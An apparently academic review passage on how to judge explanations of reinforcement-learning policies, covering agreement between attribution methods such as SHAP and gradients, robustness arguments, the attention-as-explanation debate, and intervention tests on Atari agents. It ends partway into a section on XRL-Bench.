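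The four configurations have three, five, seven and nine inputs, so two random rankings would have a 1 in 945 chance of sharing the top input in all four. The match on pressure is therefore very unlikely to be luck, although the two methods could still share a bias. They agreed less closely on the lower ranks. With three compressors and three forecasts, SHAP ranked the level of the first compressor above the first forecast, and gradients ranked them the other way round. If these two inputs held second and third place and all other ranks matched, the rank correlation would be 0.96, but the methods would share only one of their top two inputs.

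Gradients also gave pressure a larger lead over the other inputs than SHAP did. Scaling could explain this, because normalised pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3 while a forecast can run from 0 to 1, so equal slopes would give pressure a smaller SHAP contribution. The reversal between compressor levels and forecasts needs another cause, since their ranges are similar. The researchers suggest interactions between inputs. A threshold could also cause the reversal. Where the policy reacts to a compressor switching on, the slope is nearly zero on both sides of the jump, so an average of gradients will mostly miss it.

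The researchers call the match "robust evidence" that pressure and forecasts govern the policy, but their design supports a weaker claim. They averaged gradients over 800 random states and SHAP values over a separate sample of 120, so the two methods never explained the same set of decisions. The random states may also include combinations of values that the factory never produces. Both averages use absolute values, so they can't show whether the methods agree on the direction of each input's effect.

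The researchers ran a useful control by applying SHAP after only five rounds of training, when it ranked the first compressor's level above pressure and the forecasts. SHAP's higher ranking of pressure in the finished policy therefore depends on training, not merely on how the researchers scaled the inputs. They didn't repeat the control with gradients, which might have ranked pressure highly from the start. They describe the early SHAP ranking as incorrect. An engineer would find it implausible, but a barely trained policy may really depend on the compressor level, in which case SHAP correctly described a bad policy.

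### Attackers and defenders in simulated networks

In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to attack computer networks in Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim. They were mainly interested in how strategies develop during training, and used SHAP and LIME to show what explanations of single decisions leave out. They applied both methods to a policy saved at episodes 10 and 25, and explained the same action, a remote probe of a Linux machine.

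At episode 10, both methods gave small scores spread over many features. By episode 25, both gave the largest positive score to a feature recording the Linux probe's success, and negative scores to features recording failures. Only LIME also picked up an early signal from successful probes of Windows machines. Goel and colleagues read this as a sign of broader exploration, but a single LIME run can produce such a signal by chance, so the first check would be to repeat it with other random seeds.

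Goel and colleagues interpret the growing size of the SHAP scores as increased confidence. Over the same period, the range of the policy's raw action scores grew from about 1.25 to about 14.5. SHAP values add up to the difference between an output and its average, so they tend to grow as the outputs spread out. If the methods were explaining the raw score, both would have shown growth whichever features mattered, so their agreement on growth is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. Their agreement on the most important feature is better evidence, though it comes from one action at two points in training.

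*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares SHAP with ablation on agents that defend a network. Ablation means withholding a feature and measuring how much worse the agent performs. SHAP ranked information about the adversary's access first and information about its scans second for all the defenders, whichever attacker they had trained against, and the researchers saw the same trend in the ablations. With three types of feature, two random rankings agree completely one time in six, so a match for a single agent would be weak evidence, but a match across several agents is stronger. Ablation also measures lost performance directly, whereas a second attribution method would only produce another set of scores.

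### Where agreement tends to appear

In most of these studies, the methods agree on the most important input but differ on lower-ranked ones. The top input is pressure for the compressed-air policy and the successful probe for the attacker. The lever study by Remman and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because its two versions of SHAP agreed about the target angle but divided credit differently between whole groups of inputs.

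Afifi's results show that a coarse claim is not automatically safe. The methods ranked different constraint types first, even though constraint types are about as coarse as a routing explanation can get. Grouping removes disagreements within a group, such as which of two neighbouring customers matters more, but it doesn't correct for a method that consistently favours one group, for instance because of that group's units.

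The finding that held up in the routing study was a comparison between two policies. If gradients overstate capacity by 20 percentage points for both decoders, the error disappears when the analyst subtracts one share from the other. In practice the errors won't be identical, as the gap between 7 and 20 points shows, but the direction of a difference can hold up even when the shares do not. This suggests that when methods can't agree on what a policy relies on most, the analyst can ask whether it relies on the route's state more than another policy does.

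Almost all of this agreement has been judged informally rather than measured. Carbone's "appear comparable" is a verbal judgement. Goel and colleagues put two pairs of charts side by side, and the compressed-air study shows SHAP and gradients in the same bar chart. Afifi calculated agreement rates for retrained policies but compared the attribution methods by their average shares. Lack of testing is an old complaint. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier review of 25 papers from 2017 to 2019 that found disappointingly little testing.

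Bar charts draw the eye to the tallest bar, which can badly mislead readers about how well two methods agree. With seven inputs, as in the compressed-air configuration where the methods differed, two methods could share the top input but rank the other six in opposite orders. Their charts would still seem to agree about what matters most, although the rank correlation would be −0.25. Both sets of values were already available in the compressed-air study, and running the two methods on the same 120 states would have allowed a correlation to be reported for each state, with signs, for very little extra computation.

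## Whether agreement is evidence that an explanation is right

When SHAP and gradients both ranked pressure as the most important input to the compressed-air policy, the researchers took this agreement as support for both explanations. That is reasonable if the two methods measure the same thing, are usually right and tend to make different mistakes. The last condition is often the hardest to meet, because many explanation methods query a policy in similar ways.

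### The argument from agreement

The argument has three premises:

1. Both methods address the same question about the policy, such as which feature most affects the probability of braking.
2. Each method names the correct feature more often than a random guess would.
3. The methods' errors are largely independent, so an error by one method doesn't make the same error by the other more likely.

If all three are true, a shared answer is probably correct, because two methods that err independently will rarely identify the same wrong feature.

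The first premise fixes the meaning of "correct". In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) make this a precondition for any comparison. They would not, for example, compare a SHAP explanation of a model's overall behaviour with a LIME explanation of one decision. The same objection applies to comparing SHAP values for a policy's expected return with gradients of its braking score.

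The second premise is difficult to check without a known correct explanation to compare against. Support for it has to come from the method's theory or from tests on models that researchers built to work in a known way.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose a policy has ten features and two methods each select the true top feature with probability 0.7. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to select any of the other nine. If the errors are independent, both methods are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49. Both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and they select the same wrong feature in a ninth of those cases, or with probability 0.01. The methods agree half the time, and when they agree they are right with probability 0.49/0.50, or 98 per cent.

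Now suppose that in a share $s$ of states the methods behave as one, so they are right together or name the same wrong feature. With accuracy $p$ and $n$ features, the probability that a match is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{sp + (1-s)p^2}{s + (1-s)\left[p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{n-1}\right]}$$

| Share of states in which the methods behave as one | How often they match | Probability that a match is correct |
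|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

In the last row, the second method's agreement leaves the chance that the answer is right at 70 per cent, the same as with the first method alone. Even the small amount of sharing in the second row more than triples the chance that an answer both methods give is wrong, from 2 per cent in the first row to 7 per cent.

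The match rate alone is not enough to tell which row applies. Two methods that match in 90 per cent of states might each be right 95 per cent of the time and err independently, so that a match is almost certainly correct. They could also each be right only 70 per cent of the time, but be bound to give the same answer, right or wrong, in 80 per cent of states and err independently in the rest. A match would then be correct only 73 per cent of the time.

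Adding more methods helps only if their errors are independent. Three independent methods that all name the same feature are right 99.9 per cent of the time. But if all the methods are bound to give the same answer in half of the states, three methods that agree are right 78 per cent of the time, and ten that agree only 71 per cent. The figure falls because ten independent methods would rarely all agree, so when ten do agree, it is probably in a state where they were bound to.

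Errors can also coincide without any copying. If one feature is a tempting wrong answer, for instance because of its units, and every mistake falls on it, two otherwise independent methods match wrongly with probability 0.09 instead of 0.01. A match is then correct 84 per cent of the time. The reliability of a match also depends on how accurate the methods are. With independent, evenly spread errors, a match between two methods that are each right 30 per cent of the time is correct 62 per cent of the time. If each is right 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, a match is still correct only 10 per cent of the time. Below that accuracy, a match makes the named feature less likely to be the right one.

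### Robustness in other sciences

Philosophers of science have long studied the same argument under the name of robustness analysis. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes it as finding what stays the same across several independent ways of measuring or deriving a result, working out how widely it holds, and explaining where it fails. If each of $m$ independent ways fails with probability $p_0$, all of them fail with probability $p_0^m$. If each fails 30 per cent of the time, two will both fail 9 per cent of the time, and three will all fail 2.7 per cent of the time.

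The formula applies only to the parts of an analysis that the methods don't share. If two explanations of an Atari agent use the same code to group pixels into objects, a bug in that code affects both. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a bug that would spoil every result, the risk of a wrong answer remains at least 10 per cent, however many more methods using that code are added.

Wimsatt calls agreement between methods "illusory" robustness when the methods only seem independent, and gives an example from evolutionary biology. Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms. Nearly all implied that group selection rarely matters. Yet when Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, it had strong effects, even when selection on individuals opposed it. The models differed in many ways, but each made at least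 three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Each assumption made group selection look weaker than it is. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so Wimsatt attributes the bias to shared habits of simplification.

Explanation methods can also share limitations. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients usually return one score per feature, so all three divide the joint effect of the two cars' speeds between those features. Even if their scores matched perfectly, they would not reveal the interaction.

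Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that statistical independence is the wrong standard for judging whether two methods differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then saw the same motion in other pollens and in powdered minerals. These experiments shared the water, the lighting and most of the procedure, so a fault in one would probably have affected the others. They still counted as diverse evidence, because the mineral experiments ruled out the idea that a vital force in living matter caused the motion. In Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when it would probably give the same result if the favoured hypothesis were true, and probably would not if a particular rival were true.

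Suppose gradients rank the gap first for the braking policy. The analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the policy relies most on the gap, a 40 per cent chance that the ranking merely reflects the gap's units, and a 10 per cent chance of some other cause. A second method that corrects for units would rank the gap first with probability 0.9 if the policy relies on it, and 0.1 otherwise. If it does rank the gap first, the probability that the policy relies on it rises to

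$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.1} = 0.90$$

A second method with the same sensitivity to units would rank the gap first with probability 0.9 under either of the first two hypotheses, and its agreement would raise the probability only to 55 per cent. Schupbach shows more generally that ruling out a rival explanation adds more when the rival was plausible and fitted the earlier results well.

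The analyst can therefore choose the second method by asking what else could have produced the first result.

| Other possible reason for the first ranking | Second method that could rule it out |
|---|---|
| A gradient is large because the feature's unit is large | Integrated gradients or SHAP, which measure contributions |
| Masking created a state unlike any in training | A gradient at the logged state, or masking with values from similar logged states |
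| The reference input is extreme for one feature | The same method with a different reference |
| A surrogate tree uses a correlated substitute for the real feature | Occlusion applied to the policy itself |

In the compressed-air study, gradients might have ranked pressure first only because of its steep slope. SHAP ruled out that explanation, since it also accounts for pressure's narrow range and still ranked pressure first.

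In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account for some experiments but argues that it fails for many comparisons between scientific models. A person's weight doesn't by itself explain the reading on a bathroom scale, because the scale must also work. Similarly, a policy's reliance on the gap explains why SHAP ranks the gap first only if SHAP, as the analyst configured it, can detect that reliance. Harris also argues that Schupbach's account cannot support a model's result when the models being compared make incompatible assumptions about the system. Explanation methods resemble experiments because they query the real policy, but many also simplify it as models do, for example by fitting a linear model.

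Schuster and Boge apply robustness analysis to explanation methods, and add that the methods must also give different explanations when the models or decisions differ. If two methods ranked the gap first in every state, including on an empty road, they would agree perfectly but explain nothing. Each method must also, on its own, give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Schuster and Boge present these conditions as necessary, and acknowledge that researchers still have to measure how strongly meeting them correlates with the explanations being correct.

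### How explanation methods come to share errors

Occlusion, LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP all hide features and measure how the policy responds. If they replace the hidden features with values that never occur in practice, all four measure responses to impossible states. For example, suppose a car's battery voltage always stays between 11.9 and 12.1 volts, and changes within that range don't affect braking. The braking score in one logged state is 10. Replacing the gap with its "absent" value lowers the score by 3, setting the voltage to zero lowers it by 6, and doing both lowers it by 9. Occlusion, Shapley values and a LIME model with both features all give 3 to the gap and 6 to the voltage. They agree exactly and correctly describe what happens at zero volts, but the voltage doesn't affect how the car normally drives. A gradient at the logged state would give the voltage a score of zero.

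Gradient methods share a different weakness. When the braking score is saturated, as in the earlier example, the plain gradient and gradient times input assign zero to every feature, and so does SmoothGrad if the noise is small. The three methods would then agree that no feature matters.

Some methods are identical on simple functions. If the explained quantity is linear,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

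the slope for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so integrated gradients returns $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Occlusion returns the same number, because replacing $x_i$ with $x'_i$ changes the output by exactly that amount. So does the Shapley value under the marginal rule, because the change is the same whichever other features are present. Their agreement follows from algebra and would be just as perfect with random weights. Running a second of these methods checks the code, but it provides no further evidence about the policy. Networks of ReLU units are linear within regions of their input space, so the methods also coincide when the state, the reference and every mixture of the two fall within one region.

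Sarpong and Commey list other links between explanation methods that comparing heat maps would not reveal. One common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through a network, equals gradient times input for ReLU networks without bias terms. A standard version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the input nears the reference.

Experiments with text classifiers suggest how much a shared algorithm can raise agreement between explanation methods. Neely and colleagues compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP: Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT each had a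 τ between 0.39 and 0.60 with the SHAP version built on it. The two SHAP versions, which share a name and a theoretical goal but use different algorithms, had a τ of only 0.04 to 0.18 with each other. Because a shared algorithm raised agreement so much, Neely and colleagues left the pairs made up of a method and its own SHAP version out of their averages.

The first and third premises therefore conflict. Methods that explain exactly the same quantity, with the same reference and the same rule for absent features, are easy to compare but likely to share errors. Using different specifications makes the errors more independent, but the methods may then differ even when both are correct. Which methods to compare depends on the claim. To check that software has calculated Shapley values correctly, the analyst should keep the specification fixed and change the algorithm, for example by comparing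 sampled values with exact ones. To support the claim that the policy relies on the gap, the analyst should change the specification and check whether the gap still ranks highest.

### Comparing with a trusted method or looking for convergence

A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes two established uses of agreement. Some researchers compare a new method with one they already trust, usually SHAP because of its theoretical basis, or occlusion for saliency maps. Others compare several methods, treat none as the reference, and take high agreement as a sign that the methods are converging on a reliable explanation.

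Comparing a new method with a trusted one works well when the trusted method defines the correct answer. For example, Beechey and Şimşek trained a network to predict Shapley values, so exact Shapley values are the correct answers for it. A match shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that Shapley values are the right way to explain the policy. The comparison is misleading when the trusted method may be wrong, because a less accurate method can then get a higher score. If the trusted method identifies the true top feature 70 per cent of the time, a perfect new method will match it only 70 per cent of the time, while a copy that reproduces all its mistakes will match it every time.

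Looking for convergence between methods avoids treating one of them as the standard, but it relies more on their errors being independent. Kumar and colleagues (2020) warn that validating one explanation method with another can spread shared biases and assumptions. This objection applies both to looking for convergence and to checking one method against a standard. How serious it is depends on which biases the methods share, so the choice of second method matters more than the number of methods.

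### The dispute over attention weights

The longest dispute about agreement concerns language models, not policies. Many neural networks contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weighted average over the positions in a text. Researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reason for a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence implies another. They reasoned that if attention were a faithful explanation, its weights should correlate with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and records the change in output.

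Their main models use a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes each text in both directions. For comparison, they tested a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure.

| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
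| Hospital notes on acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gradients and leave-one-out generally correlated with each other more strongly than either did with attention, by over 0.2 on average.

The higher figures for the simple encoder illustrate two of the premises. A BiLSTM's attention weight belongs to a position whose internal representation mixes information from the surrounding words, while a gradient belongs to a single word, so the two may differ because they describe different things. The simple encoder avoids this problem because each position represents one word. But because Jain and Wallace calculated the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, a word's gradient in this encoder contains its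 attention weight as a factor, so the two are partly correlated by construction.

Jain and Wallace did not treat the other measures as ground truth, and they conceded that how much correlation a reliable explanation needs is subjective. They also changed the attention weights directly. In one negative film review, the model put most weight on "waste", but very different weights that emphasized "was" produced practically the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the weights of trained classifiers and measured the effect. They concluded from these tests, rather than from agreement between explanation methods, that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

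Neely and colleagues objected to the correlation test itself. For the BiLSTM, attention again looked like the outlier, because the other methods had an average τ of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention. But on DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly more (0.17) than they agreed with each other (0.11). If low agreement disqualified attention, it would disqualify nearly every method tested. Neely and colleagues concluded that the test is unsound, partly because a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings could be equally faithful.

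They also replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, a control that Wiegreffe and Pinter had used in an earlier reply to Jain and Wallace. The BiLSTM's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all five datasets. Those models hardly relied on attention, so its failure to explain them is weak evidence about models that do. On DistilBERT, equal weights reduced accuracy on one task from 78 to 60 per cent.

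The critics differ on what to do instead. Neely and colleagues first recommended diagnostic tests of each method. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, recommends trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit their intuition. That would replace a weak test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility. Bastings and Filippova, whom both versions cite, ask why anyone should use attention when other methods exist specifically to measure importance. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance. They still judged it unsuitable as an explanation after experiments on people's trust and reliance. Their result concerns usefulness to people, so it doesn't settle whether attention is faithful on those tasks.

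The dispute matters for policies that use attention, as Afifi's routing policies do in their encoder. Neely and colleagues are right that a low correlation between methods doesn't refute an explanation. But their objection also applies to a high correlation, which several later papers presented as proof that modifying an attention mechanism had made it more faithful. Once researchers choose a modification because it raises agreement, the agreement is no longer an independent check on faithfulness.

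### Agreement without a match to measured effects

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared agreement between methods with the effects of interventions. They studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on sentences from film reviews. They obtained 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features. They then trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a review is positive. One probe was linear and used all the features, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of them.

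They explained the probes' outputs with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, which here multiplied each gradient by the input's distance from an average. To measure causal effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The main test covered all 116 features and changed each only at the last word's position, where they had also calculated the attributions.

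On the neural-network probe, the correlation between the methods' rankings was 0.80 for integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 for integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input. The rankings' correlations with the measured effects were much lower.

| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
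| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two values of 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On the linear probe, the three methods gave identical results, as the algebra predicts, with correlations of 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction. The probe's raw weights had a higher correlation for direction (0.41) and a lower one for size (0.10). When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction.

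They also calculated explanations for individual sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, these explanations had small positive correlations with the direction of the effect (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other), while scores averaged over all sentences had negative correlations. In another test, they added or removed a sentiment word and checked whether the methods scored the features that changed higher than random features. SHAP ranked a changed feature above a random one 79 per cent of the time after an addition, but only 52 per cent of the time after a removal, which is close to chance.

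Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness. Their results show that methods can agree closely yet match the measured effects only weakly, but two features of the design may explain much of this gap. The first is that the attributions explain a probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. The attributions are exact by construction for the linear probe, yet they still match the effects in GPT-2 only weakly, perhaps because the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

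The second is how they averaged the scores. For the linear probe, a feature's overall score is its weight multiplied by the difference between two averages, one from 2,000 evaluation sentences and one from 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. This would explain why the overall scores failed on direction while the raw weights did not. All three methods used the same background sentences and so shared this noise, and that shared error may account for some of their agreement on the other probe.

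The correlations don't carry over to control policies, because an attribution for a policy usually explains the policy's own action score, with no probe in between, and its features are sensor readings or pixels instead of internal features. The two design problems still apply. Many reinforcement learning systems train a separate network to estimate the return, and methods that agree about what drives that estimate may all be wrong about what drives the action. A shared background sample can also give several methods the same sampling error, which the analyst can detect by giving each method a different sample.

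### When disagreement shows that a method is wrong

In the ten-feature example, two methods with independent errors disagree half the time. When they disagree, each has a 42 per cent chance of being right, and there is a 16 per cent chance that both are wrong. These percentages stay the same if the methods always give the same answer in some states, because those states produce no disagreements. Shared errors therefore weaken the evidence from agreement but not from disagreement, so it is worth investigating why two closely related methods differ.

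When two methods disagree, a third can help decide between them. If the third method is also right 70 per cent of the time, errs independently and names the same feature as the first, the first method's chance of being right rises from 42 to 94 per cent. If the third method is only a variant that repeats the first method's answer, the chance stays at 42 per cent.

The example assumes there is one true top feature. A disagreement proves an error only if both methods are meant to calculate the same quantity under the same specification, and the difference is larger than sampling noise. Two programs that estimate the same Shapley values with the same reference cannot both be right if one assigns 0.34 to the gap and the other assigns 0.10. The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is less certain evidence of error. If an analyst reads both as estimates of the same Shapley values, at least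 one must be a poor estimate. Neely and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that the two are not interchangeable.

An analyst can settle some disagreements between methods by running the policy. Suppose one exact counterfactual search reports that the smallest change that alters an action takes two steps, and another finds a one-step change. The analyst can try the one-step change, and if the action changes, the first search was wrong. The analyst can also refute a claim that the policy ignores a sensor by finding one realistic state in which changing only that sensor's reading changes the action.

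Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. Tests can also fail to separate conflicting explanations. Afifi's routing explanations conflicted but scored equally well when the data of the top-ranked customer were disturbed. Still, the question often has an answer when the explanation serves a definite purpose. For an engineer deciding whether to remove a speed sensor, an attribution that gives the sensor no credit is wrong if the car no longer brakes in time without it.

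## Checking explanations by intervening on the policy or its environment

Researchers have devised several tests of policy explanations that alter the situation the agent faces, the input that reaches the network, or the network's weights. They then compare the result with what we would expect if the explanation were correct. For example, an engineer who wonders whether a car needs its speed sensor can disconnect the sensor in a simulator and watch what the car does. A second explanation method can't replace this kind of test, because it may share the first method's errors.

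### Changing the state of the game

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) begins with a survey of how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents. Of the 90 papers surveyed, 11 made a total of 46 claims using these maps. In 40 of the claims, researchers used a map to explain why the agent acted as it did, for example by saying that an agent playing Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Researchers ran further experiments for only three claims. For one, they collected more maps from further runs. For the other two, they changed what the agent saw. In Ms Pac-Man, for instance, they put an extra pellet next to a route from training, and the agent went past it, as one would expect if it had memorised the route.

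Like Fischer and colleagues in the scheduling study, Atrey and colleagues want claims that a test could refute. They suggest that each claim specify which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour this leads to. The analyst then changes the state of the game, for example by moving the bricks, and lets the game draw the new frame. In contrast, masking pixels often creates frames that the game could never draw. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the game's variables. They made three kinds of saliency map for the same altered states: gradients, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency, which paints over a whole object with the background colour and records the change in the Q-values.

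Breakout players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps tend to highlight it, so many people believe that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks and the tunnel sideways together. If the agent recognised tunnels anywhere, the highlight should have followed the tunnel at about the same strength, but it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together did not restore the highlight either.

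This undermines the map as evidence for a general aiming skill, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks one. In the altered games, Atrey and colleagues measured saliency, not where the ball went. The agent might aim only at tunnels in the usual place, or it might aim at tunnels anywhere without the map showing it. Counting how often the ball enters the relocated tunnel would distinguish these possibilities.

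Atrey and colleagues measured the agent's behaviour in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, and counting down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game.

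The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.04 to 0.27 for object saliency, −0.10 to −0.02 for blurring, and 0.26 to 0.29 for gradients. Even these weak correlations may be too high because, after an agent died, the researchers set its saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward, which can make both changes grow at the same time.

Changing only the score changed how well the agent did, so the maps were right that the policy depends on it. But comparing the maps from two altered games would not have shown which alteration did more harm. This was true of each of the three methods, so consulting all of them would not have helped.

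In the last case, Amidar's enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. The blurring method gave this some support in 1,000 logged frames, where the correlations between distance and saliency were −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else in the logged frames, perhaps the parts of the maze where enemies tend to come close, must have produced most of the original correlation, and an analyst could not have discovered this from the log alone.

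Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm. Changing the game's state can also produce inputs that are unfamiliar to the agent. For example, the game can draw a score that counts down from 3,000, but the agent had probably never seen one. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with memory.

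### Randomising the policy's weights

An explanation of what a policy has learned should change when the policy's learned weights are randomised. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applies this test to agents for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states per game. Each agent is a DQN, a network that outputs a Q-value for every action. The researchers randomised its layers one after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals.

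They tested occlusion, RISE, LIME, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and SARFA. SARFA scores a region highly only if disturbing it affects the chosen action specifically, and lower if the disturbance also affects the other actions. The maps from occlusion, RISE and SARFA changed considerably, as did LIME's, except at the edges of its image segments.

The blurring method's maps changed much less when only the output layer was random, which is a serious fault because that layer turns the network's internal numbers into Q-values. To find the cause, the researchers first replaced the blur with black circles, which made hardly any difference. They then replaced the method's score, which sums squared changes over all actions, with the change in the chosen action's Q-value. This made the maps depend far more on the output layer, so the problem was the score and not the way the method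 hid pixels.

Comparing methods might not have revealed this, because two methods that both ignore the output layer can agree closely. A map that stays the same after randomisation cannot reflect what the policy learned, but a change in the map does not show that it highlights the right things.

### Uncovering a frame a few pixels at a time

The same benchmark includes an insertion test, which measures whether the highlighted pixels are enough to restore the network's output. It starts with a completely masked frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, beginning with the most salient. After each step, the researchers recorded the output for the action the agent had chosen on the full frame. If the saliency map is good, the output recovers early, so the area under its curve is large.

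A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, so they recorded both the Q-value, as the measure of state value, and the advantage, as the measure of the action. They masked the frame with either black or random colours, and used random saliency maps as a control. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man.

| Method | State value, black | Advantage, black | State value, random colours | Advantage, random colours |
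|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Blurring method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| LIME, best of three segmentations | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
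| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black masking, occlusion did best on state value and SARFA did best on advantage. The same was true in Frostbite. In Space Invaders, SARFA again did best on advantage, but LIME did slightly better than occlusion on state value. In Breakout, LIME did best on both. With random colours and the original settings, RISE did best on state value in every game except Breakout. On advantage, random maps did better than every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

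The two outputs need separate tests. The displayed score, for example, is a good sign of how well the game is going but rarely helps to decide which way to move. In the examples the researchers examined, SARFA never highlighted the score, while the other methods regularly did. SARFA and occlusion can therefore disagree about whether the score matters and both be right.

The colour of the patches mattered more than the choice of method. Changing occlusion's patches from black to grey raised its state-value result under random colours from 0.54 to 2.98. Under black masking, the same change lowered the result from 3.08 to 0.32, which is worse than random maps. A method therefore scores well when it hides pixels in a way that suits the test, and the same kind of shared assumption can make two explanation methods agree. The researchers left out deletion tests because they considered such tests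 too similar to how these methods make their maps, but their results show that insertion tests only partly avoid the problem.

They had also tried 4,918 combinations of settings and picked ones that did well on this test, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the conflicts. The results vary a lot between states (occlusion's 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2), so small differences are best ignored, such as random maps' 0.02 lead over the best original method on advantage in Space Invaders.

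### Masking, noise and stability

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, tested explanations of policies whose inputs are mostly lists of numbers, in games that include a commercial basketball game with 520 features. They used four measures of faithfulness. Two of them set features to a reference value, usually zero, and record how often the policy still chooses the same action. This should happen rarely when the features are the most important ones and often when they are the least important. The other two add a little random noise to the features and record how far the policy's output $f$ moves:

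$$\text{prediction gap} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|$$

where $x'$ is the state with noise on the chosen features. This gap should be large for important features and small for unimportant ones. Each measure is calculated for every possible number of features and then combined into one figure.

The results below are for Cart Pole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

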